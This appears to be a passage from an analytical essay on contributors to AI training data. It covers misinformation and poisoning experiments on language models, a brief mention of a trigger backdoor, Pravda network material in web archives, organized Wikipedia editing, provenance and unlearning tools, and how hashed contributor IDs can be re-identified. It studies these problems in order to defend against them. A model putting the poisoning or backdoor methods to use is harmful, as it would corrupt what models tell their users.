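A model can also give a false answer without acting on it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each fact. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. In a game, a fixed rule then picked a capital from eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers to questions about groups of cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after matched training on true statements.

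Conversely, some models that gave the right capital when asked still lost the game more often. Retraining on the true facts restored the direct answers but not the decisions. Anyone who checks a model by asking it questions could therefore overestimate or underestimate the damage.

Tian and Rizoiu's second test used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for various fire offenses, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts included arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. Some models reproduced the story without the false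 number.

The posts made up 1.76% of the material in that round of training, a far higher share than a campaign on the open web is likely to reach. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models switched from correct to false answers abruptly at both low and high levels of poisoning. At the highest level, the switch came after about 100,000 tokens.

Contributors can also influence a model without writing anything false. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are volunteers who add sourced passages about animal welfare to articles on restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 of the group's edits. They further trained a small model on 236 passages, half from the campaign and half random Wikipedia text, and estimated how much each passage affected the model's handling of 80 questions about animal welfare. In all five runs, the ten most influential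 passages came from the campaign. For general questions about the same companies, the campaign supplied four to six of the top ten, about what chance would produce.

The authors work for animal welfare organizations and present the result as good news for advocates. The result mostly shows that text about a subject helps a model predict other text about that subject, and they acknowledge that anyone's writing on animal welfare might have had the same effect. They also measured how well the model predicted text, not what a chatbot would tell a user.

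Their estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a leading commercial model is much too low. It is based on the relative sizes of the two models' original training sets, but the effect they measured came from a short extra round of training in which the campaign supplied half the passages. The campaign's share of a commercial model's data would be minute.

#### Propaganda in a real archive

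The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has looked for propaganda in AI training data. It has focused on the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that use AI tools to publish millions of items. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 English-language items from the network, up from 37 a year earlier, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026).

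DFRLab could not test whether models had learned this material, because most of it is newer than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the large public model available for the test. As a comparison, it gave the model the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. But DFRLab could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages.

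An archived page may never reach a model, perhaps because the developer filtered it out. A model that can recite an article also might not endorse it when someone asks about the subject. DFRLab cites Souly and colleagues' experiments as proof that 250 documents can compromise a large model's answers, but those documents made models produce gibberish after a trigger, not repeat propaganda.

Contributors' text changes models, but how much a small group can achieve depends heavily on the subject, and its chances are best where little other text exists. None of these teams trained a model as large as those behind today's leading chatbots, or showed a small group changing such a chatbot's answers about a widely covered subject.

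### Organized editing on Wikipedia

The best-known accusation of organized influence came in March 2025, when the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) claimed in its report *Editing for Hate* that at least 30 Wikipedia editors were working together to slant articles on Israel and the Palestinians. The ADL identified the group by looking for accounts that edited related pages within a short time of each other, then compared it with three other groups of 30 editors.

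| Group | Messages mentioning another member, past 12 months | Edits to the same page within an hour of each other, past 10 years | The same, past 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused editors | 1,012 | 71,855 | 19,605 |
| Most active editors of the main article on the Gaza war | 234 | 45,925 | 16,063 |
| Most active editors of the article on China–US relations | 36 | 4,961 | 815 |
| Random sample of Wikipedia's 5,000 most active editors | 6 | 486 | 42 |

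The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The ADL chose the group for its short gaps between edits, so it would be expected to have the shortest gaps. The random sample is a poor comparison because editors with no subject in common have little to say to each other. The Gaza war editors are the fairest comparison, and in the latest year they edited in quick succession almost as often. They exchanged far fewer messages, but these were on public talk pages, where Wikipedia wants editors to settle disagreements. Its rules forbid private coordination, which public messages can't establish.

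The ADL also noted that some of the accused edited for up to eight hours without a break, and asked whether someone was paying them, but it offered no evidence that anyone was. Its examples of content are more useful because readers can check them. In October 2023, an editor moved the statement that several governments designate Hamas as a terrorist group from the second paragraph of the Hamas article to near the end of the fourth. The page history shows exactly what changed, though people can disagree about whether the change was biased.

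Other investigators had already found that some of the same editors coordinated privately on Discord, a chat service. The ADL adds that an advocacy group, Tech for Palestine, appears to have recruited volunteers to edit. The site indefinitely banned one of the campaign's leading editors.

Wikipedia's editors rejected the ADL as a source on the conflict in June 2024, before either of its studies appeared. More than 40 Jewish organizations wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation that month to urge reform, according to Jewish Insider (2025). The ADL is therefore a party to the dispute it studied, which is a reason to check its evidence but not to dismiss it. Wikipedia's own Arbitration Committee had banned several of the 30 editors from the subject before the first study came out.

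In October 2026 the ADL followed up with *Damage Done* (2026). According to Israel National News' *ADL* (2026), the ADL found that coordinated activity had fallen by about 95%, but that nobody had systematically reviewed the banned editors' work. On six prominent articles, 91% of what one banned editor had written was still in place. The ADL also counted 19 accounts still shaping the subject, eight from the original group and 11 new.

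Hill and Shaw, in their study of wikis that began to require accounts, treated text that survives later edits as a sign of quality, while the ADL treats it as a sign of neglect. Only someone who reads the passages can tell which it is. The ADL also found that the 11 new accounts made the latest edit to about six in ten of 229 articles, but this is even weaker evidence, since the latest edit may have been a minor correction.

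#### Links to a pro-Kremlin network

In March 2025 researchers at the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, working with the Finnish company CheckFirst, reported finding 1,907 links to the Pravda network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) gives 922 links on Russian Wikipedia, 580 on Ukrainian and 133 on English. The researchers worry that the links launder material from sanctioned Russian state media, and that models then learn from the articles.

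The search did not reveal who had added the links, or why. The Ukrainian pages often documented Russian military losses and used words such as "invasion", which does not fit the Kremlin's line. Some editors may have cited the sites because they looked like local news. The researchers see signs of a deliberate strategy in the timing and in overlaps between languages, but a war covered everywhere at once would produce similar patterns.

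DFRLab also asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about the network's material, and none of their answers included a warning about its source. Knowing the names of Wikipedia's editors would not have prevented this, because the failure concerns how chatbots find and present web pages.

### Which contributors should have to answer?

If influence alone created a duty to be identifiable, the animal welfare volunteers would have that duty, though they broke no rules. So would Marshwren, whose sentence may be the only one online about the bridge, and countless forum posters and programmers. Most people who want contributors named therefore focus on a smaller group. Lawmakers have tended to choose editors by their subject or their record of misconduct, while Larry Sanger, who helped found Wikipedia, would choose them by rank.

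#### The letters from Congress

On April 30, 2025, 23 members of Congress from both parties wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation about antisemitism and coordinated editing (Office of Debbie Wasserman Schultz, 2025). They relied on the ADL's first study and pointed out that language models use Wikipedia's content in their answers. They asked when Wikipedia verifies "the identities and affiliations of editors", including those who often edit politically sensitive articles. They worried that editors might be working for Iran, Hamas or other adversaries of the United States.

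The Foundation's general counsel replied on May 15. Ed Martin, then the acting US attorney for Washington, D.C., also sent the Foundation a letter that spring.

On August 27, James Comer and Nancy Mace, the Republicans who lead the House Oversight Committee and one of its subcommittees, made the most specific demand. They cited the ADL study and Châtelet's *Exposing Pravda* (2025), an Atlantic Council article based on the research into the Pravda network. In their announcement, *Comer and Mace Investigate Efforts to Manipulate Information on Wikipedia* (House Oversight Committee, 2025), they gave chatbots' growing reliance on Wikipedia as one reason for the inquiry.

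Comer and Mace made six requests, covering the period since January 2023, and gave the Foundation two weeks to respond. They wanted records of possible coordination by foreign states and by academic institutions, the Arbitration Committee's records of disputes, Wikipedia's editorial policies, and any analysis of bias concerning Israel. Their fourth request was for "identifying and unique characteristics", such as names, IP addresses and activity logs, of every account that the Arbitration Committee had acted against.

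They said they wanted to learn how Wikipedia responds to manipulation and how often it "creates accountability". Wikipedia's policies, its analyses and a list of its disciplinary decisions would help with that, but editors' names would not, because whether the Arbitration Committee handled a case well depends on what the account did.

The fourth request also selects the wrong people. It covers everyone the Arbitration Committee had disciplined, whatever the subject, so the list would include an editor who lost privileges for insulting others over an article on trains. Wikipedia has already held these contributors to account. The list would omit editors who have escaped discipline, including the 11 accounts that the ADL later identified, and anyone who added a Pravda link without coming before the committee.

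The Foundation said that it was reviewing the request and welcomed the chance to discuss "the integrity of information on our platform", according to Smallbones, Bri and Kolbe in *US Congress probes, mayor whitewashed, AI stinks*, in the Signpost. Its statement left open whether it would hand over anything that identified an editor, and whether Congress could force it to is a separate legal question. The Foundation rarely hands over such data. In the first half of 2025 it received 30 requests for user information and granted one, in part, according to HaeB and Bri in *Larry Sanger returns with "Nine Theses on Wikipedia"; WMF publishes transparency report*. It also keeps little data about editors that it could hand over.

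#### Sanger's proposal

Sanger published a narrower plan, *Reveal who Wikipedia's leaders are*, in September 2025. It counts 62 accounts that belong to at least one of English Wikipedia's three most powerful groups: the 15 members of the Arbitration Committee, the 49 CheckUsers and the 16 bureaucrats, who can appoint and remove administrators. Only nine of the 62 (14.5%) use what appear to be their full real names, including two of the arbitrators.

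Sanger compares these people to the leaders of a newspaper, whose careers suffer if they abuse their position. He wants the Foundation to publish their legal names and short biographies. In return, it would help them deal with threats and stalking, insure them against lawsuits and perhaps arrange payment. Anyone unwilling could step down without being named. He says he opposes doxxing them and supports anonymity online in general.

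The plan rests on a better principle than the House request, because the duty comes with an office that people can decline. It also fits the philosopher Alfred Moore's view that people who use power in collective decisions owe others a stronger kind of justification. The case is strongest for CheckUsers, who can see private data about other editors.

But the 62 do not decide what models learn. An arbitrator can ban Marshwren but has no more say than Marshwren over what the article on the bridge should contain. Naming all 62 would have identified only those of the 30 editors in the ADL's study who happened to hold these positions. The plan addresses a reasonable but different concern, their power over other volunteers.

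It would also expose the people most likely to receive threats, since Forte and colleagues' interviews suggest that the danger grows with rank. Sanger accepts this risk as part of running a powerful publication. One commenter on his essay worried that a rule for the powerful few would gradually be extended to ordinary contributors. Another pointed out that Sanger had just published a list of people he did not want anyone to dox.

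Wikipedia editors disagreed about the idea. In replies to HaeB and Bri's article, one editor refused because volunteers have no government force to protect them, though he would admire anyone who came forward voluntarily. Another would require arbitrators to disclose their names. HaeB noted that Sanger had already tried a real-name rule at Citizendium, the encyclopedia he started in 2006, and that he draws no lessons from it in his essays.

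### When would a legal name have helped?

The argument for tracing contributors depends mainly on the claim that only a known person can answer for what they wrote. For each case where someone influenced a model's training data, one can check how people discovered the influence, how they could reverse it, and what knowing the contributor's name would have added.

| Case | How people discovered it | How to reverse it | What a legal name would add |
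|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda links on Wikipedia | Searching for known web addresses | Remove the links and reject the sites as sources | Whether the network's own staff added them |
| Pravda pages in Common Crawl | Searching the archive by web address | Filter out the sites before training | Nothing, since the sites are known |
| The ADL's 30 editors | Public edits and talk pages, plus leaked or infiltrated chats in some cases | Rewrite the passages and ban the accounts | Whether anyone paid or directed them |
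| Animal welfare campaign | The group's own records | Nothing to reverse, unless editors find the passages unbalanced | Nothing |

Nobody needed a legal name to find or fix the text in any of these cases. The ADL's main demand in October 2026 was that the Foundation audit the banned editors' work, which requires only their usernames. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat pages with open comment forms as riskier, and DFRLab wants developers to filter archives by website. Both methods use the text's source and don't require knowing who wrote it.

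Names are more useful for finding out why someone wrote something. In *US Congress probes, mayor whitewashed, AI stinks*, Smallbones and colleagues discuss a San Francisco Standard report about an unidentified editor who had removed criticism from the article on the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie. After two edits, this account was responsible for 54.5% of the article's text. Any editor could restore the criticism, but voters might reasonably want to know whether the mayor's staff or consultants were involved, and the page history can't show that.

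The contributor's employer is what matters with a drug company's publicist, but sometimes a rough location is enough to raise suspicion. Stanford's *Inauthentic Editing* examines the 2020 election in British Columbia, when people in the province edited Wikipedia articles to flatter one party leader and disparage his rival. Most of the partisan edits came from IP addresses or from accounts that had never edited before. Researchers could see those addresses because Wikipedia still published them at the time.

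Defenders of tracing can reply that names are mainly for deterrence. A publicist loses little when Wikipedia bans an account but might lose clients if a newspaper printed the story. This argument is good for publicists but much weaker for the foreign agents who worry Congress, because a government can give its agents false papers or pay a local resident to edit under a real name. A naming rule would most reliably deter people who would give their real names and have something to lose.

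Knowing contributors' names would also help the people they defame. In 2005 John Seigenthaler, a retired newspaper editor, complained about a Wikipedia article that falsely connected him with the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Wikipedia corrected the article without needing to know who had written it. Brian Chase, who wrote it, later admitted that he had made the story up as a joke, and apologized. If Chase had stayed silent, Seigenthaler would have had nobody to sue, because American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users write.

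## What training-data records keep about contributors

In the manipulation cases, people could repair the damage by tracing a text to its source, without learning who wrote it. A developer can do this only if it has kept provenance records, which show where each text came from and what happened to it before it entered the training data. These records can be as coarse as a list of websites or as detailed as a list of people.

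### Five levels of detail

The table shows what each level would hold for Marshwren's sentence about the bridge.

| Level | What the record holds | What someone can learn from it | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web domain | "wikipedia.org" | Whether a model learned from the site at all | Nobody, unless one person runs the site |
| Dataset | The name, date and license of a Wikipedia dump | Whether the license allows the use, and which collection to drop | The people who compiled the dataset |
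| Page | The article's title and web address | Which articles to correct or filter out | Everyone in the page's public history |
| Record | A link from one line of the training file to the article | Exactly which lines to delete, and which tokens they became | The same people as at page level |
| Contributor | Marshwren's username beside each of those lines | Everything Marshwren contributed, and whom to credit, pay or question | Marshwren, across every source in the dataset |

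The risk to contributors' anonymity rises unevenly as records become more detailed. The address of a Wikipedia page exposes its dozens of editors only slightly, since a stranger still has to work out who wrote what. For a personal blog, a page address or even a domain name leads straight to the author. The risk usually rises most when records identify individual contributors, because they then gather each person's scattered writing in one place.

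### Domains and the EU's public summaries

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, which gives a coarse record of provenance. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a company that crawled the web must list the top 10% of the domains it used, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

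The company must also name every "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets it used for that type of material. It can describe smaller datasets in general terms without naming them. For the total amount of text, it only has to choose one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

The template does not ask for details of individual works. The Commission explains that the law requires only a summary and that companies have trade secrets to protect, but the choice also protects contributors. Nobody could find Marshwren through such a summary, though Marshwren could learn from it that a company had used Wikipedia. The Commission hopes the summaries will help people use their data protection rights.

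So far the summaries offer little help. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, collects and grades them. According to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no company had named the specific websites it crawled. Most companies said that they had used Common Crawl, but not which of its dated versions, so outsiders could not check which pages were included. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, yet AIAL found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary, so a Reddit user could not have used it to find out whether a model had learned from their posts.

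The list of summaries has since grown. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80 summaries and 46 models that should have one but apparently don't. It gives its top grades to small, open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, and gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

Companies have had more reason to improve since August 2, 2026, when the EU's AI Office gained the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But companies are still withholding a level of detail that would endanger almost no contributor, so contributors' privacy can't be the reason.

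### Datasets

MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* reports that the Data Provenance Initiative, a team of researchers from MIT and elsewhere, audited more than 1,800 text datasets on popular hosting sites. More than 70% omitted some licensing information, and about half contained errors. The team then built the Data Provenance Explorer, a tool that summarizes each dataset's creators, sources, licenses and permitted uses. The tool lists as creators the people who assembled the dataset, many of them academics who already sign their work, but not the people who wrote the text in it.

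Dataset-level records are also enough for much of developers' debugging. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five datasets its own tag and trained two models to add the right tag to an answer whenever a developer put a special marker before the question. The tags were right about 96% of the time, averaged across the datasets. The developer could also name a dataset and have the model refuse questions related to it while answering nearly all others as usual.

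Mo and colleagues decided against giving every training example its own tag. They argue that this would take too much computing, and that a model's behavior usually comes from the overall character of a dataset rather than single examples. Their five datasets covered subjects as different as medical advice and invented authors, so the models could tell them apart more easily than two batches of forum posts. A small classifier that the researchers trained separately for the same task did slightly better than the models, at about 98%. Still, if a company wants to know why its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, "the medical forum dataset" is a useful answer that doesn't name any contributors.

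### Signatures inside photographs and videos

Some provenance information is attached to the work itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an alliance of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for adding a signed history to a photo, video or other file. The history can include the camera, the editing software, the time and place, and every change to the file.

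An earlier version of the C2PA standard based trust on the identity of whoever signed a file, although the signer could use a pseudonym or remain anonymous. According to C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation*, the standard has focused since version 2.0 on "machine" identity, meaning the device or program that produced the file. People who want to attach a name can use an extension from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group.

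A photographer whose name is left out can still be traced, because the device signs with a digital certificate that the issuing authority can always recognize. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes Google's partial solution, which is to use a new certificate for every picture taken on its Pixel 10 phones. This prevents strangers, but not the issuer, from telling that two pictures came from the same phone. Hiding the signer from the issuer takes more advanced cryptography, for which Paquin has built prototypes.

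People can also remove some sensitive details before sharing a file. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by the American nonprofit World Privacy Forum, notes that a publisher can delete the location but not the list of edits, and that the file will show the deletion. An election expert who tried the system on an observation mission warned that the metadata can identify a particular smartphone and its owner. If people decline to take part, software may treat their files as less trustworthy because they lack credentials.

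This matters less for volunteers' text than for their pictures, because a plain text file can't carry an embedded C2PA record. An editor who illustrates the article with a signed photograph of the bridge could reveal more about themselves through that picture than through fifteen years of edits.

### Working backwards from generated code

A developer can sometimes reconstruct provenance afterwards instead of recording it in advance. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the training data for the likely source of code written by a model. The system uses a neural network to convert the code into a list of numbers and retrieve the 100 most similar snippets. It then cuts the code into overlapping five-character pieces, keeps some of them as a fingerprint, and ranks the 100 snippets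 by how much of the fingerprint they share.

The second program is a standard plagiarism detector, which performs poorly when searching billions of files on its own. In a test with 100,000 snippets, some with renamed variables, the combined system performed as well as the detector on fragments of 30 tokens and up to 5.4% better on fragments of 60 or more. The combined system works only if somebody has kept the training data and allows it to be searched. A match does not prove copying, because two programmers may have written similar code independently.

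Once the system finds a source, it can attach the author and license recorded there. Gurioli and colleagues stress that it does not infer authors from their coding style. This makes it much safer than deanonymization tools that do, because it repeats only what the programmer chose to publish with the code, which may be just a pseudonym.

### OriginBlame and a request for removal

The most detailed working example of contributor-level provenance is OriginBlame, software that Xue released in July 2026 to help contributors. When someone asks a company to remove their writing, the company usually cannot find it once the data has been packed for training. It can then discard the whole dataset or do nothing, and it will normally do nothing.

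OriginBlame does not work out who wrote a text. It copies that information from a source that already has it, such as Wikipedia's page histories, and keeps it in three linked layers:

- The author layer has an entry for each contributor, with a name, an email address, an ID computed from the two, and a mark that shows whether the person has withdrawn.
- The section layer has an entry for each source file, with its location, license, year and list of author IDs.
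- The record layer has an entry for each line of the training data, with a code computed from the line's text and a pointer to the sections it came from.

Suppose that Marshwren's edits are in such a dataset and that Marshwren wants them out. The company would proceed as follows:

1. It looks up Marshwren in the author layer and changes the mark from "false" to "true". Nothing else changes yet.
2. The software finds every section whose author list includes Marshwren's ID, then every record that points to one of those sections. The result is the "forget set", a list of the lines to remove.
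3. The company can preview the deletion and then carry it out. The software refuses to delete any line unless someone has first withdrawn the author or section behind it.
4. If the company has already converted the text to tokens, a separate index shows which stretches of the token file came from those lines. The software produces a string of ones and zeros that marks the documents to forget.
5. The company leaves the marked material out of its next model. If it wants to change an existing model, it passes the list to an "unlearning" program, which tries to reduce the influence of particular training data without training the model again from the start.

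Xue tested the software on 219,555 Chinese Wikipedia articles edited by 482,543 contributors. The records added about 23% to the storage needed for the tokenized data. Finding everything connected with one contributor took less than a tenth of a second.

A contributor may want a text removed because it is a forum post they now regret or a photo caption that gives away a home address. Removal could also make the contributor harder to identify, since Desai and colleagues found that a model's ability to name an author depends most on how much of that author's writing was in its training data. Whether the law entitles someone to removal is a separate question. A contributor need not reveal a legal name to request it. Marshwren, for example, could prove ownership of the account by posting an agreed message from it.

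#### What the over-deletion figures measure

Xue simulated removal requests from four accounts, two of them bots, in a sample of 10,000 articles. Xue's "over-deletion" factor is the ratio between the number of records that OriginBlame would delete and the 10,000 that the company would lose by discarding everything.

| Account | Records connected with it | Over-deletion if the company discards the whole dataset |
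|---|---|---|
| InternetArchiveBot | 7,953 | 1.3 times |
| A very active account | 1,712 | 5.8 times |
| KLBot2 | 499 | 20 times |
| A less active account | 99 | 101 times |

Both over-deletion figures in the paper's abstract, 101× and 1.3×, describe the crude method, applied to different accounts. The abstract's wording, that OriginBlame cuts over-deletion "from 101× to 1.3×", makes the two look like before-and-after figures. Each figure is the inverse of that account's share, so the saving is greatest for people who contributed least.

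The largest "author" is a bot because the test counts everyone who ever edited an article as an author of its latest text, whatever they changed. InternetArchiveBot repairs dead links in footnotes by pointing them to archived copies, so it has edited most articles but written almost none of their sentences. Data cleaning often removes the links it added. It still counts as an author of nearly 80% of the sample, with the same status as someone who wrote a whole article.

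The factor therefore also understates how much of other people's text disappears. Every record connected with the four accounts came from an article with several contributors, and OriginBlame deletes whole records. If Marshwren withdrew, the company would lose the entire article about the town, including what other editors had written about its church and railway. Xue gives someone who contributed one line the same right of withdrawal as someone who contributed everything. An editor with a grudge who had corrected commas in 10,000 articles could therefore have all those articles removed.

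A finer method would be fairer to the other editors. WikiWho, a 2014 program included in Xue's comparison of existing tools, attributes each word of a Wikipedia article to an editor, but it has no function for withdrawing someone's work. Even with word-level records, cutting one person's words out of a shared paragraph would leave broken sentences, so a company might do better to rewrite or drop the paragraph.

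Software is easier to divide among its authors, because Git records who last changed each line. Xue tried this on the source code of Linux, which Linus Torvalds started. In a set of 1,000 files, removing every file that Torvalds had touched would have deleted nine times as many lines as removing only his own lines. For all 44,222 files the factor was 1.3, but the two results are hard to compare because most of those files were attributed more roughly, by who had changed each file most often.

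#### Why the model did not fully forget

Deleting a contributor's lines from a dataset protects the contributor from future models but doesn't change a model already trained on those lines. Xue tested two unlearning methods on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. This model had been further trained on questions and answers that another model wrote from 10,000 of the Wikipedia articles. Xue tried to make it forget the material connected with each of three accounts and, for comparison, random sets of records of the same size.

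The table gives results for the more effective method, negative preference optimization, which trains the model away from the answers in the forget set. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better for text the model should keep. The last two columns show how many of the supposedly forgotten answers the model could still complete from part of the text.

| Account's share of the training text | Perplexity on text to keep, after forgetting the account's records | The same, after forgetting random records | Account's answers still recoverable | Random answers still recoverable |
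|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35.9% (InternetArchiveBot) | 7.0 | 7.5 | 50% | 5% |
| 11.3% | 6.3 | 7.5 | 88% | 45% |
| 5.4% | 6.5 | 7.4 | 79% | 15% |

Before unlearning, the model had a perplexity of 5.0 on the text to keep and could complete 76% of answers. Removing a chosen account's records did less damage to the rest of the model's knowledge than removing random records, but the model retained far more of the text it was meant to forget. The second method, which disrupts the model's internal representation of the unwanted text, barely made the model forget anything.

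Xue suggests that the model had absorbed the knowledge in a form that no longer corresponds to particular records. Wikipedia is a hard case because one editor's contributions cover unrelated subjects and other editors have written about the same facts. If three other articles mention that the bridge reopened in 1954, a model can unlearn Marshwren's sentence and still give the date. Xue does not rule out that the unlearning was too weak. Each test ran only once, on one small model, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

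A company with good records can keep a contributor's writing out of its next model with little effort, but it can't yet promise to remove that writing from the current one. The records also have to exist from the start, since OriginBlame can't add them to a dataset already built without them.

### Why removing the names is not enough

A company can use a list of everything each contributor wrote to handle removal requests, but a harasser can use the same list to target someone. Xue recognizes this danger and recommends restricting who may search the records. For sensitive data, Xue advises deleting names and email addresses from the author layer, keeping only the IDs, and recording which ID belongs to whom in a separate encrypted file.

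Each ID is a hash of the contributor's name and email address. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and the same text always produces the same string. OriginBlame uses SHA-256, which is practically impossible to reverse, so the ID appears to protect the name.

An attacker can identify a contributor by hashing guesses, without reversing the hash. If someone suspects that one of a company's 500 employees wrote a piece of code in the dataset, they can hash each employee's name and email address and look for a match, which takes an ordinary laptop a fraction of a second. SHA-256's 256-bit output offers no protection when the input is easy to guess. Picking out one person from a known list of 482,543 takes only about 19 bits of information.

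Lists of likely contributors are easy to find. The public history of Linux includes its programmers' names and email addresses, so anyone could copy and hash them all to undo the anonymization completely. Wikipedia publishes its editors' usernames but not their email addresses, so an ID built from its dumps can hardly include secret information either, though an attacker would recover a username such as "Marshwren" and not a legal name. The attack also works in reverse, because someone who already knows a person's name and email address can check whether that person is in the dataset and list all of their work.

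A company could mix a secret key into each hash or replace the hashes with random numbers. Either would stop an outsider from matching the hashes against a list of known identifiers. But the company would still hold the key, or the table linking the numbers to contributors, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand. Each person's records would also still share one ID, so anyone who found out who wrote one post would know who wrote the rest.

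#### The page leads to its editors

A second weakness, which better hashing would not fix, is that each entry in the section layer includes the location of its source file. The Wikipedia test had one file per article, so someone who finds the article's title in the location can look up its editors in the page history. Deleting the title would not prevent this, because a web search for the bridge sentence would find the article.

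On Wikipedia, the author layer reveals nothing that the page history did not already show. The added danger comes from combining sources. Suppose a company buys a forum's posts along with its users' email addresses, then adds the public history of an open-source project. A person may have used a pseudonym on the forum and their legal name in the code, with the same email address for both. The author layer would show the two names together, although neither website did.

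Misuse would also be hard to detect. Xue says that the software's log can help control who looks up contributors, but explains in the same paper that the log leaves out read-only searches to save space. An employee could therefore list everything one person had written without the log recording it. The software also keeps information about withdrawn records. It moves their details into an archive so that a company can reverse a deletion, and the log keeps a dated entry for each withdrawal. A contributor's request to be removed from the dataset may therefore create a new record about them.

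Companies that use Wikipedia could avoid most of this by keeping only page-level records. If each record includes the article's title, as records in NVIDIA's Curator already do, the company can wait until Marshwren asks for removal and then look up Marshwren's public list of edited articles. In Xue's test every record came from one article, so this would produce the same forget set without a permanent file of contributors. The method fails when the source has no public history or has deleted it. A company that buys forum posts privately has to keep some link to each author if it wants to honor removal requests.

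#### A scheme that records everything

*Sovereign Context Protocol* (Panchigar, Rush and Canabarro, 2026) proposes a system that goes further than OriginBlame because it aims to pay contributors. AI companies would request content through a server that logs each request, along with the company's identity and the license terms. Contributors could read the log, revoke permission and receive a share of the revenue in proportion to how much of their content the companies had used. If the fund for a month were $1,000 and one person's posts made up 2% of that month's weighted total, that person would get $20.

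The logging puts the burden of explanation on AI companies, which few other schemes do. But the server also offers a "unified cross-platform profile" of each contributor, with a biography and a list of their accounts. It computes a trust score from factors such as follower count, account age and presence on several platforms. Someone who keeps a pseudonymous account separate from the rest of their life would therefore tend to get a lower score.

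Panchigar and colleagues list five kinds of attacker, including companies that keep data after a license expires and contributors who inflate their scores, but none that tries to identify contributors. They have so far tested the system on ten invented contributors, so they could still add this kind of attacker.

### Paid annotators

Paid annotators have no public page history, but published datasets can still include information about them. Researchers often release an identification number for each worker and sometimes the worker's age, gender, country and education. Others can then use the identification numbers to check whether one person supplied half of the labels, and the demographic details to check whether, for example, older and younger people disagree about which remarks are offensive.

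A worker ID is a pseudonym, and how well it protects a worker's privacy depends on the system that issued it. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, identifies each worker by a string of letters and digits. In 2013, Matthew Lease and colleagues pointed out that Amazon used the same string for the worker's customer account. Researchers had published these IDs in datasets, believing they were anonymous, but anyone could paste one into a web address and open the worker's Amazon profile, which might show a name, a photograph, product reviews and a wish list.

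Demographic details can identify a worker without any such link. Suppose a dataset describes 1,000 annotators by country (40 options), age group (5), gender (2) and level of education (5). That makes 2,000 possible combinations, and if people were spread evenly over them, about 60% of the annotators would have a combination that no one else shared. Real workers are spread unevenly, so those from countries with many annotators are harder to identify, while the only woman over 60 from a small country is easy to pick out.

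Even if a contributor's record is unique in the dataset, a stranger can't identify her from it without knowing that she took part. A colleague, a relative or a member of the same online group for annotators may well know, and could then read all of her judgments, perhaps including which jokes about religion she found acceptable. If she also wrote sample answers for the model, her writing style is another clue.

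Dataset publishers can reduce the risk by giving each worker a new random number for every dataset, using broader categories, and releasing demographic details only as totals or only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. The annotators' employer can still question careless workers or stop giving them work without the public learning any names. The European Commission's template for public summaries requires even less. A company must describe in its own words any data it paid people to label, but the form has no field for the people who labeled it.

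## How volunteer communities hold pseudonymous members to account

Paid annotators answer to an employer, but pseudonymous volunteers such as Marshwren have none, so other volunteers must question them with only a username and a public list of edits to go on. English Wikipedia has the best-documented system for doing this.

### From a disputed edit to a ban

Suppose Marshwren starts adding opening dates to articles about bridges, and the cited sources don't support them. Any editor who notices can undo the change in a click or two and ask on the article's talk page where the date came from. If Marshwren keeps restoring the dates, the editor can post a warning on the account's talk page and then report the account on a noticeboard that administrators watch. These reports consist largely of links to individual edits, so administrators can check each accusation.

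An administrator can then block the account from editing for a set period or indefinitely. Marshwren can still read the site, and can usually appeal on the account's talk page, where a different administrator decides. Blocks are meant to prevent damage. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, a block that was justified last week may no longer be justified if the trouble has stopped, and an administrator who is in doubt should consult others instead of blocking.

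A ban prohibits a person from editing the site, or certain pages or subjects. According to Wikipedia's banning policy, the community can ban someone by consensus, as can the Arbitration Committee, the Wikimedia Foundation and, for some subjects, administrators. A ban applies to the person, so editors can also block any new account Marshwren opens to get around it.

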